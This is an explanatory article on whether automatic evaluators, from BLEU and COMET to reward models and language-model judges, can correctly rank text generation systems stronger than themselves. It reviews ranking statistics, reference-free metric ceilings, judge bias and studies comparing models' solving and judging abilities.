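# Can a weaker evaluator correctly rank stronger text generation systems?

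## What does it mean for an evaluator to rank systems stronger than itself?

Automatic evaluation means using one program to grade text that other programs write. Developers of translation systems, summarisers and chat assistants depend on it because human grading is too slow and expensive for how often they compare new versions. Older graders count matching words. BLEU, long the standard in machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Most newer graders are neural networks, commonly called *evaluators*. Some learn from human ratings, and others are general language models instructed to mark or compare texts. If an evaluator stays in use while the systems it grades improve, it eventually grades text that it could not have produced.

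*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports experiments close to the case of a laboratory using last year's language model to rank this year's models. The study grouped models by the half-year of their release and used the previous group, whose abilities had already been measured, as the reference for each new one. A language model then compared transcripts in pairs. Every transcript showed a correct solution, so the judge could infer ability only from how the problem was solved. The study used these judgments to predict how well each new model would do on harder problems. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for guessing that every new model equals the average old one. In a rerun on maths problems from early 2025, judges from late 2024 did well on three conventional models (error 0.24) but badly on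 five reasoning models (error 6.20), which were then a new type that writes out long working before answering. The predictions for the reasoning models were all too low.

Whether those judges were weaker than the models they evaluated, and what they got wrong, depends on the kind of evaluator, what "stronger" refers to, and what the evaluator is asked to do.

### What evaluators take in and return

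A regression metric is a network that predicts the rating a human would give. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) starts from BERT, a pretrained network that turns text into vectors. BERT encodes a candidate sentence together with a *reference*, a trusted human-written text for the same input, and an added linear layer maps the resulting vector to a number. Training adjusts the whole network to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and human ratings. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) also uses the source sentence. Its estimator encodes the source, candidate and reference separately, computes the products and absolute differences of the candidate's vector with each of the other two, and passes these to a small feed-forward network that returns the score.

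In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) applied the recipe to Gemma 3 12B, a recent open-weight language model from Google with 12 billion parameters. They loaded its weights into an encoder, which reads text but does not generate it, and attached a regression head, which outputs a number. They trained it on ratings from 2015 to 2023 from WMT, the annual machine-translation conference and competition. Their sample input contains a Czech sentence, the reference translation "It was like having felt a draught from a grave", and a candidate that differs only in the spelling "draft". It also gives the target language as United Kingdom English, so the network has the information needed to detect the American spelling. The output is a single score on the scale of MQM, a protocol in which professional translators mark errors and a minor error generally carries a penalty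 of 1 point and a major one 5.

Likelihood metrics need no ratings at all. They use a network that can already generate text, and the score is the probability which that network assigns to the candidate given a reference or the source, typically the log-probability per token:

score(h) = log P(h | r) / |h|

where h is the candidate, r the reference and |h| the candidate's length in tokens. Prism does this with a translation model, BARTScore with BART, a general text-to-text model. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, compared twelve translation metrics on how well they order systems. Prism came third, behind two versions of COMET. Prism-src, which scores the candidate from the source alone, did worse than BLEU.

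Prism-src is *reference-free*, so it lacks an advantage that could help a weaker evaluator judge stronger systems. A reference-based evaluator can rely on the skill of whoever wrote the reference, because it has to detect whether two texts mean the same thing, which may be easier than translating. This help is limited in certain languages and domains where, according to Juraska and colleagues, machine translation already matches or exceeds human work, since the reference may be the poorer text. Evaluators also do not always lose much accuracy without a reference. In the comparison by Kocmi and colleagues, the reference-free version of COMET performed almost as well as the full one.

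Reward models come from the training of chat assistants. Developers train them on pairs of responses in which one was preferred. Given an instruction and a response, a reward model returns a single score. *JudgeBench* (2024) points out that it compares two responses only indirectly, by scoring each separately and choosing the one with the higher score.

The most flexible kind of evaluator is the prompted judge, a general language model given grading instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three formats: pairwise comparison, where the judge reads a question and two answers and picks one or declares a tie; single-answer grading; and grading with a reference solution in the prompt. A judge can also rank a whole list at once and explain its verdict. These formats can give different results. According to *LLMs-as-Judges*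 (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a judge may give one text a 5 and another a 4 without reliably picking the first in a direct comparison, and its pairwise verdicts may not be transitive.

### From item scores to a ranking

All of these evaluators judge single outputs or single pairs, which is the *item level* (translation researchers say segment level). Ranking systems requires combining the scores at the *system level*. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Each system answers the same instructions, and the evaluator gives each answer one score. An aggregation rule then reduces each system's scores to one number, and sorting those numbers gives the ranking. *JuStRank* used this procedure to rank 63 systems on 500 instructions, then compared the result with a *gold ranking*, the order that counts as correct. Its gold ranking came from Chatbot Arena, a website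 where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Elsewhere the gold ranking comes from expert graders or from answers that a program can check.

In a hypothetical example, systems A, B and C each respond to four inputs, and both experts and an evaluator score the responses from 0 to 100.

| Input | A, experts | A, evaluator | B, experts | B, evaluator | C, experts | C, evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
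| 1 | 85 | 74 | 78 | 70 | 60 | 52 |
| 2 | 90 | 78 | 86 | 76 | 70 | 60 |
| 3 | 75 | 66 | 68 | 64 | 50 | 44 |
| 4 | 70 | 62 | 72 | 86 | 60 | 48 |
| Mean | 80 | 70 | 76 | 74 | 60 | 51 |

The gold ranking is A, B, C. The evaluator's ranking is B, A, C.

*Pairwise accuracy*, which Kocmi and colleagues proposed for translation metrics, is the share of system pairs for which the evaluator's difference has the same sign as the human difference. For A against B, the experts' difference is +4 and the evaluator's is −4, so the evaluator gets this pair wrong. The experts' and evaluator's differences are +20 and +19 for A against C, and +16 and +23 for B against C, so it gets both of these pairs right. Its accuracy is therefore 2/3, or 67%. Kendall's τ is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here gives (2 − 1)/3 =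 0.33. It ranges from −1 to 1. Without ties, pairwise accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2.

Pearson's correlation r uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It multiplies each system's deviation from the experts' average by its deviation from the evaluator's average, sums the products, and divides by the overall spread:

r = 244 / √(224 × 302) ≈ 0.94

That looks like near-perfect agreement, even though the evaluator picked the wrong winner, because System C is far below the other two. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found that such outliers often lead to falsely confident conclusions about translation metrics. Using a rank correlation only partly solves the problem. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on the evaluation of search engines, warns that a larger and more varied set of systems can inflate the correlation even if the evaluator struggles to tell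 the best ones apart.

The item-level results in the table are just as misleading. The evaluator orders the three responses to every input as the experts do, so it gets all twelve item-level comparisons right. The system ranking is still wrong because the evaluator gives B's fourth response 86, while the experts gave it 72. Counting wins instead of averaging scores would correct the ranking, since A beats B on three of the four inputs.

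Judges that only return preferences need a rule of this kind anyway. The Bradley–Terry model, a common choice, gives each system i a strength s_i, sets the probability that i beats j to e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)), and fits the strengths to the observed verdicts. To reduce the number of comparisons, the judge can compare every system with one fixed opponent, called the anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) examines this set-up.

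Any pairwise accuracy must also be reported with a measure of how far apart the systems are. In Kocmi and colleagues' data, COMET correctly ordered 83.4% of the 3,344 system pairs. On the 1,717 pairs where the difference in human scores was statistically significant, COMET's accuracy was 96.5%, and BLEU's rose from 74.6% to 88.2%. Some of the apparent errors therefore came from nearly equal systems, whose order in the human scores may itself be due to chance.

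### Better, larger, newer, or beyond the training ratings

A *stronger* system here mainly means one that does the graded task better than the evaluator would, as judged by ground truth or human experts. People also call a model stronger because it is larger or newer. For a learned metric, a stronger system can also mean one whose outputs are better than any in the metric's training ratings. A system can be stronger in one of these senses but not the others.

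COMET is the clearest example of an evaluator ranking systems stronger than itself. It consists of an encoder and a regressor and cannot generate text, so every working translation system is better at translation than COMET, yet COMET ordered most of them correctly. MetricX-25 is built from Gemma 3, a multilingual text generator. Juraska and colleagues replaced the text output with a score, and the resulting metric beat its predecessor at the item level. A model that can do a task may still grade it badly. Zheng and colleagues show GPT-4 misjudging an elementary maths problem that it solves when given the problem alone.

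Size is a poor guide too. In the comparison by Gera and colleagues, a reward model with 8 billion parameters reached τ = 0.82 against the human ranking, level with GPT-4o and marginally above a Llama model with 405 billion (0.81). In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes on nine systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached τ = 0.89, while the larger and newer Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.67. Of the 36 pairs of systems, Haiku put 34 in the same order as the Arena voters did, and Opus 30. Han and Kim caution that this shows Haiku's preferences are closer to those of Arena voters, not that its verdicts are more correct.

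A system's newness affects an evaluator only through what comes with it, such as higher quality or a different kind of output. Sellam and colleagues describe *quality drift*, in which a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to tell apart the best systems of 2019. A new but mediocre system does not cause this problem. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, which studied past model releases, found no detectable growth in pairwise judging error as a new model's ability exceeded that of the best yardstick model, in any of four domains. Judging collapsed with reasoning models, which solved problems in an unfamiliar way. Hiding their reasoning text roughly halved the error, though with so few models the difference was not statistically significant. This evidence suggests that a change in the kind of output can increase a judge's error more than a rise in quality does.

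### Grading, ordering and measuring

People also want different things from an evaluator. Someone who filters translations or trains a model on preferences needs correct grades for single outputs. Someone who chooses between two versions of a product needs the correct ranking. A safety team that must decide whether a model has crossed a threshold needs an estimate of the model's true score. *GEMBA-MQM* (2023) says that automatic metrics are mainly used to rank systems, for example when deciding whether to deploy a new model.

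An evaluator can be good at ranking systems and much worse at judging individual items. In the 2025 WMT competition, evaluators built on large language models led at the system level but trailed simple reference-based metrics at the item level, including chrF, which counts shared character sequences. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) calls the result surprising and does not claim to have explained it. Han and Kim's judges show a similar gap. No judge's agreement with the human votes exceeded a Cohen's κ of 0.30 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), yet two judges ranked the nine systems with τ = 0.89. The votes themselves probably account for some of the low κ, since each item has only one user's vote.

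An evaluator can also rank systems correctly when its scores are wrong. If it scores every system 20 points too low, the order doesn't change. This partly applies to the five reasoning models of early 2025, whose predicted abilities were between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low on the ability scale. Those errors differ by at most 0.9 units, so two reasoning models further apart than that would stay in the right order. But a reasoning model could easily be ranked below a weaker conventional model, because the estimates for conventional models were roughly right.

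Whether a weaker evaluator can rank stronger systems is a question about ordering, but the other two jobs still matter. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) notes that a system's score is usually the average of its item scores. Grading errors therefore don't change the order if they shift every system's average equally. The order reverses when the evaluator's average error on a system, its *judge bias*, favours the worse system by more than the true gap. In the table, the evaluator scores A 10 points too low and B 2 points too low. This gives B an 8-point advantage, which exceeds A's true lead of 4 points, so the evaluator wrongly ranks B above A.

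## Must an evaluator be able to do the task it grades?

COMET cannot translate, yet it ranks most translation systems correctly, so an evaluator does not always need to be able to do the task it grades. But the usual version of COMET uses a human reference translation, so a translator has already done the task. The claim that an evaluator must be able to do the task is more plausible without a reference, and the main arguments for it concern that case.

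### Why the ability might be necessary

One argument holds that a judge that cannot solve a problem cannot tell a right solution from a wrong one, because grading requires knowing the correct answer, and a judge without a reference can learn it only by solving the problem. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, consider this intuitive and expect models to have trouble assessing questions they cannot solve. *JudgeBench* uses a related idea to find difficult test cases: if a model answers a question correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, it should also struggle to tell those answers apart.

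Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue from the mathematical form of the metric. A text generator has a scoring function θ(x, y), which assigns a number to each possible output y for an input x, and a search procedure that looks for the output with the highest number:

f(x) = argmax_y θ(x, y)

A reference-free metric M(x, y) also takes an input and an output and returns a number. It has the same form as θ, so adding a search procedure turns it into a generator:

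g(x) = argmax_y M(x, y)

Let g(x) be the output that a metric scores highest for input x. If a system writes something better than g(x), the metric will score it no higher, and usually lower, so it cannot detect the improvement. This argument does not apply to reference-based metrics, because they also use a reference that the generator never sees.

Deutsch and colleagues tested the argument on Prism-src, COMET-QE (a reference-free version of COMET) and QuestEval, a metric for summaries. QuestEval generates questions and answers from both the document and the summary, then checks how many of the questions can be answered correctly from the other text. The translations came from the 2019 WMT competition, with 10 to 20 systems and 18 language pairs. The summaries came from two news collections, one with summaries by 16 models and the other by 25.

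Each metric needed a different search for its highest-scoring output. Prism-src contains a translation model, so Deutsch and colleagues ran beam search, which keeps the most probable partial sentences at each step. For QuestEval, they built a summary by repeatedly adding the document sentence that raised the score most. COMET-QE has no efficient search, so they generated candidates with Facebook's 2019 translation system and *reranked* them, keeping the one that COMET-QE scored highest.

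In every language pair tested, and on both summary collections, outputs optimised for a reference-free metric scored higher on that metric than the outputs of all the real systems. From German to English, reranking raised the COMET-QE score to 0.478, while the best submitted system had 0.347. But reference-based metrics often rated the optimised outputs average or worse. The summaries optimised for QuestEval were among the worst in their collection by ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs a summary shares with a reference.

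Prism-src scores a wrong translation higher than a correct one for a German sentence meaning that a man isn't ill and only has a bad hangover. The word *Kater* means both "hangover" and "cat", and the wrong translation says he "has only one powerful cat". It scores −0.4, while the correct human translation scores −1.6, where higher is better.

Human references often scored below machine output. In German-to-English translation, all but one of the submitted systems beat the reference on Prism-src, and nearly all the summarisers beat the reference summaries on QuestEval. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that Prism-src and QuestEval favour the kind of text the graded systems produce because these metrics contain models trained on the same kind of data as those systems. The problem was milder for COMET-QE, which was trained on human ratings, including some of human translations.

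They also used the outputs that each metric scored highest as substitute references, or *pseudo-references*. They scored every translation system against these with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are. On average, the resulting scores correlated at 0.95 with Prism-src's scores and 0.92 with COMET-QE's. The equivalent figure for QuestEval was 0.88. Using a reference-free metric is thus roughly equivalent to comparing a system's outputs with the metric's own pseudo-references. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that the metrics will give misleading scores to systems that are better than these pseudo-references, and that researchers should use such metrics to diagnose systems and not to measure progress.

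### Does the ceiling put real systems in the wrong order?

The metric has a ceiling by definition, but it can still correctly order the systems people actually compare. Suppose experts give three systems' translations of a sentence 90, 75 and 50 points, and a metric gives them 80, 68 and 40. Of all possible translations, the metric gives its highest score, 95, to one that deserves 70. It therefore ranks that translation above two better ones, but it still orders the three systems correctly. The error matters only if someone submits that translation or something close to it.

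An evaluator that grades translations against a hidden answer key can also rank systems correctly when their translations are better than the key. A translation loses points wherever it differs from the key, even if the difference is an improvement. The ranking is right as long as worse translations differ from the key more than better ones do. It is wrong if a poor system's translations are closer to the key than a better system's, for example because the poor system learned from the same data.

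Deutsch and colleagues did not show that this happens often enough to spoil a ranking. They used reference-based metrics to judge the optimised outputs because collecting new human ratings was too expensive, and they list this as a limitation. An earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues (2021) checked whether Prism-src ranks systems too high when their wording is close to its own translations, and found no such pattern. Deutsch and colleagues respond that their high correlations do demonstrate a bias, but they accept that the earlier study found no evidence of harm to the rankings.

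The ceiling argument also applies equally to Prism-src and the reference-free version of COMET, but in the comparison by Kocmi and colleagues, only Prism-src of the two ranked systems much less accurately than full COMET did. Whether a metric learned from human ratings or plain translations probably matters more than whether it has a ceiling.

The ceiling becomes a practical problem when developers optimise against the metric, by reranking with it or training on its scores. This moves their outputs towards g(x), where the metric is most likely to be wrong. The jump from 0.347 to 0.478 is an example, since it did not come from a new translation system.

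### Checking without solving

In some fields, a judge can check an answer without having to find it, contrary to what the argument from knowledge assumes. Finding the prime factors of 987,643 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 23 × 23 × 1,867 gives that number. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mentions factorisation and a second example from convex optimisation, where a solver can supply a *dual certificate*, a set of numbers that proves no better solution exists. Checking the certificate is far easier than finding the solution.

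A translation or an essay comes with no such certificate, but scoring it still avoids the search that writing it requires. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a translator has to find a good sequence among about 10^89 possible sequences of 20 words, while an evaluator only has to score the one it is given. This also weakens the claim that a reference-free metric is a generator, because COMET-QE could choose among the candidates from Facebook's system but could not have written any of them. An evaluator can also reject an answer without knowing the right one if the answer contradicts itself or ignores a condition in the question.

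Whether models really check better than they produce is an empirical question. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) proposed measuring it with three quantities:

- G is the average quality of a single answer from the model.
- D is the quality of the answer that a discriminator, a model trained to predict whether an answer is open to criticism, picks out of N attempts.
- C is the quality when the choice among the N attempts depends instead on how severe a flaw the model's written critique identifies.

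If D is higher than G, the model can recognise better answers than it typically writes. C is harder to compare with D, because a human checked whether each critique was valid. On simple tasks C was higher than D, which the paper attributes to the human's help.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) found signs of the opposite gap when it compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summarisation and common-sense questions. In one version of each task, the model wrote a response and crowd workers decided whether it was acceptable. In the other, the model had to pick the right response from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at writing but did worse than people at picking. On one summarisation dataset, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were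 subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases.

Both models are now old. The comparison is also with people, so a model could be worse than people at picking and still pick more accurately than it writes. Even so, GPT-4's fall to 19% means that a model could write good summaries without reliably recognising them.

*JudgeBench* compared solving and judging on the same questions. Each of its 350 pairs contains one right and one wrong answer by GPT-4o to a question that the model answered correctly only some of the time. Each judge sees every pair twice, with the answer order swapped, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. The table shows what percentage of the questions each of four models from 2024 solved and what percentage of the pairs it judged correctly.

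| Model | Maths, solved | Maths, judged | Coding, solved | Coding, judged | All, solved | All, judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.7 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 40.3 | 47.1 |

The overall scores for solving and judging are close, and *JudgeBench* concludes that the two abilities are highly correlated. But the models judged maths better than they solved it and judged code worse than they wrote it. With only 56 maths and 42 coding pairs, the sizes of these gaps are uncertain, but their directions were the same for all four models. So whether checking an answer is easier than producing one seems to depend on the task.

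Judging and solving scores also have different baselines, because a judge that guesses can be right about half the time, while a solver that guesses does much worse. *JudgeBench* compares its judges with 50%, which is a little too strict because a judge that flipped a coin for each verdict would choose correctly in both orders only 25% of the time.

Some small reward models, which are trained to grade answers, judged GPT-4o's answers more accurately than GPT-4o did. One with 8 billion parameters chose the right answer in 62.3% of pairs, compared with 56.6% for GPT-4o. The Llama model of the same size, prompted as a judge, chose correctly in 40.9% of pairs, so training for grading allowed the small evaluator to outperform GPT-4o.

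Newer judges score much higher on JudgeBench. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports scores under two conditions for seven recent models (Kimi-K3, Muse-Glimmer-30B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two Qwen models and two Gemma models). Six of them exceed 75% in both conditions, and Kimi-K3 reaches 93.5% in one. The scores may cover only part of the benchmark, since they are all consistent with a set of 154 pairs, the size of its knowledge category. They show that GPT-4o's near-chance result is out of date, but not that a weaker judge can grade a stronger model, because the answers still come from GPT-4o and the judges are now much more capable.

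### Judging problems beyond the evaluator's reach

Son and colleagues tested their assumption with a benchmark called KUDGE, whose challenge set has an easy and a hard level. The hard level uses 99 questions in Korean and English from GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o wrote 32 solutions to each question, and the researchers selected one that reached the right answer and one that did not. An evaluator had to pick the correct solution. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

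On the easy level, which uses college and high-school questions, the four judges averaged between 70% and 77%. On the hard level, the best result in either language was 64.6%, by Llama 3.1 405B in English. With 99 questions, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so most of the judges' results are compatible with guessing.

The four reward models did far worse, averaging between 9.6% and 26.8%. Son and colleagues suggest that these models were too small for such questions. But guessing would score about 50%. A model that scored 10% preferred the wrong solution nearly every time, so something about the wrong solutions must have raised their scores. Other reward models in the same Skywork series as the two lowest-scoring ones scored 62% and 64% on JudgeBench, which also used answers by GPT-4o, so good grading on one set of hard questions evidently doesn't carry over to another.

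KUDGE cannot show that the judges did poorly because they could not solve the questions. Son and colleagues did not measure which questions each judge could solve. They also used a model with 7.8 billion parameters to write the solutions for the easy level and GPT-4o for the hard one, so question difficulty and generator strength increased together.

Zhou and colleagues separated these factors. They used 15 models, mostly open-weight with 2 to 72 billion parameters, as both generators and judges on more than 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model attempted every problem 64 times. The researchers measured a model's ability by its success rate, and a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all the models. The judges then marked up to eight answers per problem from each generator as correct or incorrect, without a reference answer. Where possible, half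 of those answers were correct.

Harder problems made the judges reject right answers more often but had no consistent effect on their ability to spot wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the answer they are grading, so a mistake in their solution leads them to reject a right answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. This is the best direct support for the argument from knowledge, though it leaves most of the wrongful rejections unexplained.

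Wrong answers from stronger generators were harder to spot. When judging maths answers, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared the generators on problems where each had produced at least one wrong answer, so the result isn't simply due to strong generators failing only on the hardest problems. Weak generators often contradicted themselves or made other visible slips, while strong ones tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, which gave the judge fewer signs of an error.

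A judge that catches 17% of errors is nearly useless for filtering answers one at a time, but its effect on a ranking is less obvious. When a strong generator is compared with a weak one, missed errors raise the strong generator's score and exaggerate its real lead. A wrong ranking is more likely between two strong generators, if the one that makes more errors also makes errors that are harder for the judge to catch.

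Better solvers were generally better judges, but the strength of the relationship varied with the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's own success rate, with correlations above 0.9. On hard maths problems it levelled off at about 65%, where 50% is chance, and on hard problems in the other two fields it hardly rose. Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as a filter for maths answers. When the answers came from strong generators, the more capable GPT-4o had little advantage, and filtering with either judge raised the share of right answers by at most about 10 percentage points. Part of the reason may be that strong generators leave fewer errors to remove, but the errors the judges missed also limited the gain.

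Much newer models still miss many faults. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for solutions that reach the correct answer by an invalid shortcut. In one, a model asked to identify a thallium salt recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed that it had the stated proportion of metal, but never checked the other candidate salts. Scientists with doctorates labelled 300 solutions that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written for olympiad and research-level problems in maths, physics and chemistry. The same three models judged the solutions as a panel, and no model voted on its own work.

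The panel missed 39% of the faults the experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. It caught 76% of the faults in maths, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry. Ren and colleagues explain that a judge misses faults when it cannot solve the problem itself, because finding them requires redoing the scientific work.

They report no test of this explanation on individual problems, and some of their other results fit it poorly. In a separate run, the three models correctly answered 53% of hard problems in maths, 37% in chemistry and 28% in physics. If the panel missed faults because it couldn't solve the problems, it should have missed the largest share in physics, but it did so in chemistry. However, the samples contained only about 26 confirmed faults in physics and 32 in chemistry, so that difference could be chance.

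An earlier version of the judge, which used a single model, also missed a fault that it could probably have caught. It accepted a solution's claim to have checked exhaustively that 987,643 was prime, although the number is 23² × 1,867. The expert found the error by doing the arithmetic. A frontier model can surely divide 987,643 by 23, and better instructions or a calculator might help when a judge is able to do a check but doesn't do it.

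### Does solving a problem help a model to judge it?

Researchers disagree about whether models that are good at solving problems are also good at judging answers. According to *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), *JudgeBench* reported a strong correlation between the two abilities, while Zeng and colleagues (2025) argued that they do not necessarily go together. Lin and colleagues point out that both sides compared only total scores on whole datasets, which can rise together simply because some models are better at everything. Researchers need to look at individual problems to learn whether solving a particular problem helps a model judge answers to it.

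Lin and colleagues tested 11 judges on 21 tasks, with 100 questions per task. Three models, with 8, 8 and 70 billion parameters, wrote the answers, and the judges marked each answer correct or incorrect. Judging was measured with the F1 score, which combines the share of correct answers that a judge accepts with the share of its accepted answers that are correct. A judge's ability to solve a question initially seemed to matter a great deal. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.8 as a judge on questions it had solved itself and 32.7 on questions it had not.

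Much of that gap comes from the answers rather than the judge. Questions the judge gets wrong tend to be hard, so the answers it grades on them are more often wrong. The judges were also lenient. Averaged over the datasets, the share of answers each judge marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. A lenient judge is more accurate when more of the answers are right, whether or not it can solve the questions. Even on MMLU-Pro questions they had solved themselves, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 were only around 60% accurate when grading wrong answers.

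To correct for this, Lin and colleagues recorded three facts about each question as 1 or 0: whether the judge solved it (G), whether the judge's verdict was right (J), and whether the graded answer was right (A). They then calculated the partial correlation between G and J, which removes the linear effect of A from both:

r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)]

A value of 0 means that solving the question has no remaining linear relation to judging it, and a value near 1 means that the two almost always go together. The main results give 33 values, from 11 judges on three datasets. Of these, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. Some of the low values may arise because the strongest judges solved nearly everything on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so G varied too little to correlate strongly with anything. This problem is smaller on MMLU-Pro, yet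 all 11 values there were between 0.13 and 0.29.

These weak correlations are compatible with the strong ones in Zhou and colleagues' work, which compared different models and found that better solvers are usually better judges. Lin and colleagues compared each model's verdicts across questions and found them only slightly more reliable on questions the model can solve. Solving ability is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing a judge, though it is a poor guide to which of that judge's verdicts to trust. However, Lin and colleagues mostly used judges stronger than the models being graded, and the link could be tighter for a weak judge grading answers it could not have written.

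The link also depends on how the judge works. In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues put the judge's own answer into the prompt as the reference. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 values exceeded 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, this method improved judging only for models that could solve more than about half of the questions. A judge that marks answers against its own solution needs to be good at the task, because it will reject a right answer whenever its own is wrong. Judges that look for contradictions, test an answer against the conditions in the question, or compare it with a trusted reference depend less on their own ability to solve the problem.

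## How can a fallible judge order systems correctly, and when does it reverse the order?

A judge that often misjudges single answers can still rank two systems correctly, because the ranking depends on averages over many answers, and averaging cancels random mistakes. If the judge's mistakes consistently favour the worse system by more than the difference in quality, it will rank that system higher however many answers it reads.

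### Averaging removes random error and keeps bias

Suppose that system B gives the better answer to 60% of prompts and system A to the other 40%. A judge compares their answers to 1,000 prompts and picks the better one 65% of the time, whichever system wrote it. B wins a comparison if its answer is better and the judge is right, or if its answer is worse and the judge is wrong:

0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.53

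So B should win 53% of the comparisons. The actual share varies between sets of prompts, with a standard deviation of √(0.53 × 0.47 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points. A comes out ahead only if B's share falls more than 3 points below 53%, which happens about 3% of the time. The judge therefore ranks the two systems correctly about 97% of the time, even though it is wrong on more than a third of the prompts.

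More generally, if B is better on a share w of prompts and the judge has the same accuracy a whichever system is better, B's expected lead over 50% is (w − ½)(2a − 1). This lead has the right sign whenever a is above 50%, but it shrinks as a falls. Here it shrinks from 10 points to 3, so this judge needs (10/3)², or about 11, times as many prompts as a perfect judge to detect it equally reliably.

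Now take a judge that is right 60% of the time when B's answer is better and 70% of the time when A's is. Its overall accuracy is 64%, almost the same as before, but B's expected share of wins is now

0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.48

The table shows how often each judge would put B ahead of A.

| Prompts | Right 65% of the time on both sides | Right 60% when B is better, 70% when A is |
| --- | --- | --- |
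| 100 | 73% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

More prompts only make the second judge's wrong ranking more certain. To rank the systems correctly, the judge would have to be right more than 63.3% of the time when B's answer is better.

The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes on different prompts are independent. It also needs new prompts, because asking the judge about the same ones again adds little. Han and Kim gave each of their five judges the same 500 Chatbot Arena comparisons three times. Depending on the judge, all three verdicts matched in 81% to 100% of comparisons.

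Han and Kim also measured how many verdicts each judge needed to identify the system that voters preferred overall. They took 23 pairs of systems in which voters had preferred one system at least 60% of the time, and drew repeated samples of 25, 50 or 100 comparisons from each pair. For each judge, they found the smallest sample size that gave the same result as the full set of votes in at least 95% of the draws. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs. Human votes needed samples of 50 or more on eight pairs, so these two judges were less noisy than individual voters.

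The other three judges never reached the voters' order on 6, 8 and 16 of the 23 pairs. Han and Kim explain that the judges' win rates on those pairs were on the wrong side of 50%, or too close to it for 100 verdicts to establish the order. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which failed on 16 pairs, had 14 statistically significant preferences on pairs where the human result was also significant, and seven of them contradicted the voters. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may have contributed.

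The verdicts alone do not reveal such a bias. Suppose a judge gives B 480 wins out of 1,000. This result is expected if B is better on 60% of prompts and the judge has the bias described above, but also if B is better on 43% of prompts and the judge is right 65% of the time, whichever system is better. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), comparison data cannot separate the true quality of answers from a judge's taste in presentation, so any method of separating them relies on an assumption.

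Combining several judges does not always improve a ranking. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) shows that treating unequal judges as equally reliable can make a ranking "more confidently wrong" as data is added, because the confidence intervals shrink around biased values.

### Why a biased metric can beat a small human study

Human scores are unbiased but noisy estimates of a system's quality if people are right on average but disagree a lot about single texts. Wei and Jia (2021) describe them this way in their paper on natural language generation (NLG), *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, and describe metric scores as biased but steady. A steady estimate with a small bias can order two systems correctly more often than an unbiased but noisy one.

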